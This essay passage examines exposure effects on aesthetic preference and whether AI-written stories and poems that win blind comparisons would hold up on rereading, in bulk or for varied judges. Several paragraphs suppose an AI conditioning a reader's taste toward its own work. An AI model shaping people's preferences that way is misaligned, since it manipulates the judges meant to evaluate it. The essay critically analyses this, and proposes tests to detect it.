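Cutting concludes that exposure helps keep famous pictures famous, and rejects the idea that viewers were simply picking the better picture. The lecture experiment shows that a few glances can shift a preference. But he had matched each pair by artist, period and subject, so the two pictures were probably close in quality, and exposure may decide preferences only when that is true. The children's result is also ambiguous, because children may lack both the exposure and the experience needed to recognize quality.

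Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, repeated the experiment with paintings they considered bad, by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose glowing cottages critics despise. They also used paintings by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. More than 100 students at the University of Leeds took part. Some saw the paintings during classes, either once or four to five times, and a control group did not. The students who had seen the Kinkades liked them less.

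Liking for the Millais paintings didn't fall in the same way. A University of Leeds press release, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, even reports that students liked them more after exposure. Either way, familiarity can't be all that matters, because the same exposure had different effects on how much students liked each painter's work.

The result is weaker evidence about good and bad art in general, because the experiment compared only two painters and three of the researchers chose the Kinkades using their own artistic judgment. In their blog post about the experiment, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) suggest using exposure as a rough test of whether art is bad. They had considered Armen Eloyan's crude-looking paintings for a follow-up, but dropped the paintings after coming to like them more. They are honest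 about this, but choosing pictures this way would make the theory hard to refute. If researchers remove every supposedly bad picture that improves with exposure, the remaining ones will naturally get worse.

A later experiment shows that repeated viewing can weaken a painting's effect even when the painting wasn't chosen for being bad. In *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, Smith (2025) showed people abstract paintings three times and asked some how much they liked them and others how moved they felt. Liking hardly changed, but people felt less moved by repeated paintings than by new ones, with averages of 2.96 and 3.19 on a five-point scale. This happened even though Smith had chosen the 20 paintings that gained most from repetition in an earlier study.

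### Would the AI's winners survive rereading?

Rereading is still a good test of work that judges prefer at first sight, as long as they also reread the work they compared it with. Judges favor work that is surprising and easy to read on a first reading. By the third reading, the surprise has gone and they have had time to notice what they missed.

Suppose readers give an AI story 7.4 and a human one 6.9, but after a month and two more readings they give them 6.3 and 6.6. The AI story's score has fallen by 1.1 points and the human one's by only 0.3. Readers who came back to the stories would have been better off with the human one. If both scores had fallen equally, the AI story's initial win would look much more convincing.

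No study seems to have done this with the AI poems and stories that won blind tests. Smith ran two experiments on repeated viewing of AI-generated surrealist pictures. In the first, repetition made people more likely to think a human had made a picture, but the larger second experiment failed to reproduce the effect. In any case, several glances in one session are a poor substitute for returning to a poem over several weeks.

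Rereading is not a good test of every work. A joke or a detective story may only need to succeed on the first reading, and a comforting message only has to help on the night it arrives. But someone who rereads a poem has it in front of her, unlike a listener who has forgotten an argument months after hearing it.

### Teaching taste or conditioning it

Returning to a work also changes the person who judges it. *Machine-generated art and the envelope of taste*, an essay on a personal blog, describes art and taste as a feedback loop. Clip art, for example, once livened up presentations, but it soon became so common that people tired of it. People are already starting to tire of the phrases chatbots use most.

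A maker could also change its judges' taste to favour its own work. Human artists do this, and we call it education when it goes well. Cutting's lecture slides changed which pictures students preferred without giving them any information about the pictures, which is closer to conditioning than education.

One way to tell learning from conditioning is to test whether the new taste helps people judge other work. Suppose an AI sends a reader its unrhymed poems for a year, and her average rating for them rises from 5 to 8. If she has learned to hear rhythm in unrhymed verse, she should also get better at telling strong unrhymed poems from weak ones by other writers. She might even notice that some of the AI's lines are clumsy. If she just likes anything that sounds like the AI, she has probably been conditioned.

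It also matters whether the method would have worked equally well for worse poems. If repetition made people love Kinkade and Millais alike, it would be pure conditioning. It didn't in the Leeds study, which suggests that repeated looking sometimes involves learning. Most education mixes learning with conditioning. A literature teacher explains how a sonnet works, but also makes clear which sonnets an intelligent student is supposed to admire.

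The reader's approval at the end of the year can't show whether the reader was taught or conditioned, because either would produce it. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a similar problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines that you could become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that life is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. You can't know in advance what it would be like, and becoming one would change what you care about, so neither your present nor your future preferences seem like the obvious basis for choosing.

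Paul suggests that you can choose such experiences to discover who you will become. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to spend a year with strange poetry. But curiosity about what you would come to like is not a reason to think it is better, so it doesn't help you judge whether the AI's poems deserve their 8.

### Twenty stories instead of one

Even judges with excellent taste can miss how alike an AI's works are if they compare works one pair at a time. Suppose every human story is different and earns a 7. The AI's stories are so alike that the first one a person reads earns an 8, but each one after it earns 0.2 less than the one before. A new reader who compares an AI story with a human one will always prefer the AI's. But someone who reads 20 AI stories will rate them 6.1 on average, below the human stories' 7. She would do best to read about five of the AI's stories and then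 switch to human ones.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found a small version of this trade-off. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people each read six stories without knowing that some writers could use AI.

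Readers rated the stories in the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness. Usefulness mostly meant a story's prospects as a publishable book. Readers also said these stories did more to change what they expected of future stories. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test.

Yet the stories written with access to AI ideas were more alike. On a computed similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised a story's resemblance to the rest of its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase is about a tenth of the range of the unaided stories' scores, which was only about 8 points. So each story could seem more novel to its readers while the collection became less varied. People wrote all the stories, so the experiment tested AI's help with writing rather than fiction written by AI. *Designing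 human and generative AI collaboration* argues that changing how people and AI work together can reduce such losses of variety.

*Artificial Hivemind* examined the models' own writing by collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, answers from the same model to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Switching models added little variety, since the average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same family wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

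The similarity scores exaggerate the sameness, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas also scored above 0.8. But 61% of pairs in the original study scored that high, even with a setting meant to increase variety, so some of the sameness seems to be real. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the original models' metaphors for time, 90% of the answers compared time to a river.

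People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might bunch together too. Neither paper includes human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. In their tests, the reworded prompts that made answers more varied also made the most common idea less dominant, but they didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

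A better contest would ask judges to read 20 works by each maker and choose the set they would rather keep. An AI might still win, especially if its developers trained it to produce varied sets. Variety also matters for originality. A work that will set a new rule may look like an odd failure at first, and it will then be thrown away if everyone keeps only the highest-rated draft.

### A work no human could appreciate

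Judges can come to appreciate many works that are beyond them at first. Other works would have to be translated into a form people can perceive, as when music pitched too high for human ears is lowered by a few octaves. A novel might be magnificent even if it were too long for anyone to finish in a lifetime. It still makes sense to call such works better, because we can say what a human judge who could hear higher pitches or had more time would find in them.

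An AI might claim that a work is better than *Hamlet* even though no human would be moved by it, however much study, explanation or time they were given. If "better" means better by human standards, the claim is empty, because no improvement to a judge would make her agree while she remained human.

The AI might mean that the work is better for minds like its own. That could well be true, just as Bach's music is good for people even though dogs get nothing out of it. But the AI would then have succeeded at a different task, with different judges, rather than exceeded us at ours.

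A robust realist about beauty could say that the work is better regardless of who can enjoy it. The claim isn't contradictory, but it is hard to see what could support it. We couldn't check the work as we can check a formal proof, so we would have only the AI's word that it wasn't what Kant called "original nonsense."

The AI could offer indirect evidence that a work is better than people can tell by ranking ten increasingly difficult works in advance and having people study them in order. If those who master each work independently come to prefer it to the one before, as far as the ninth, they have some reason to trust the AI about the tenth before they understand it. They would have to make sure that the AI was teaching them rather than conditioning them, perhaps by checking that they had also become better at judging other makers' work.

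However, a ladder like this supports only claims about works slightly beyond what the people on it can already appreciate. Each success is evidence that a human who learned slightly more would enjoy the next work. Because this evidence is about what humans could learn to enjoy, it can't show that a work no human could ever learn to enjoy is better by human standards.
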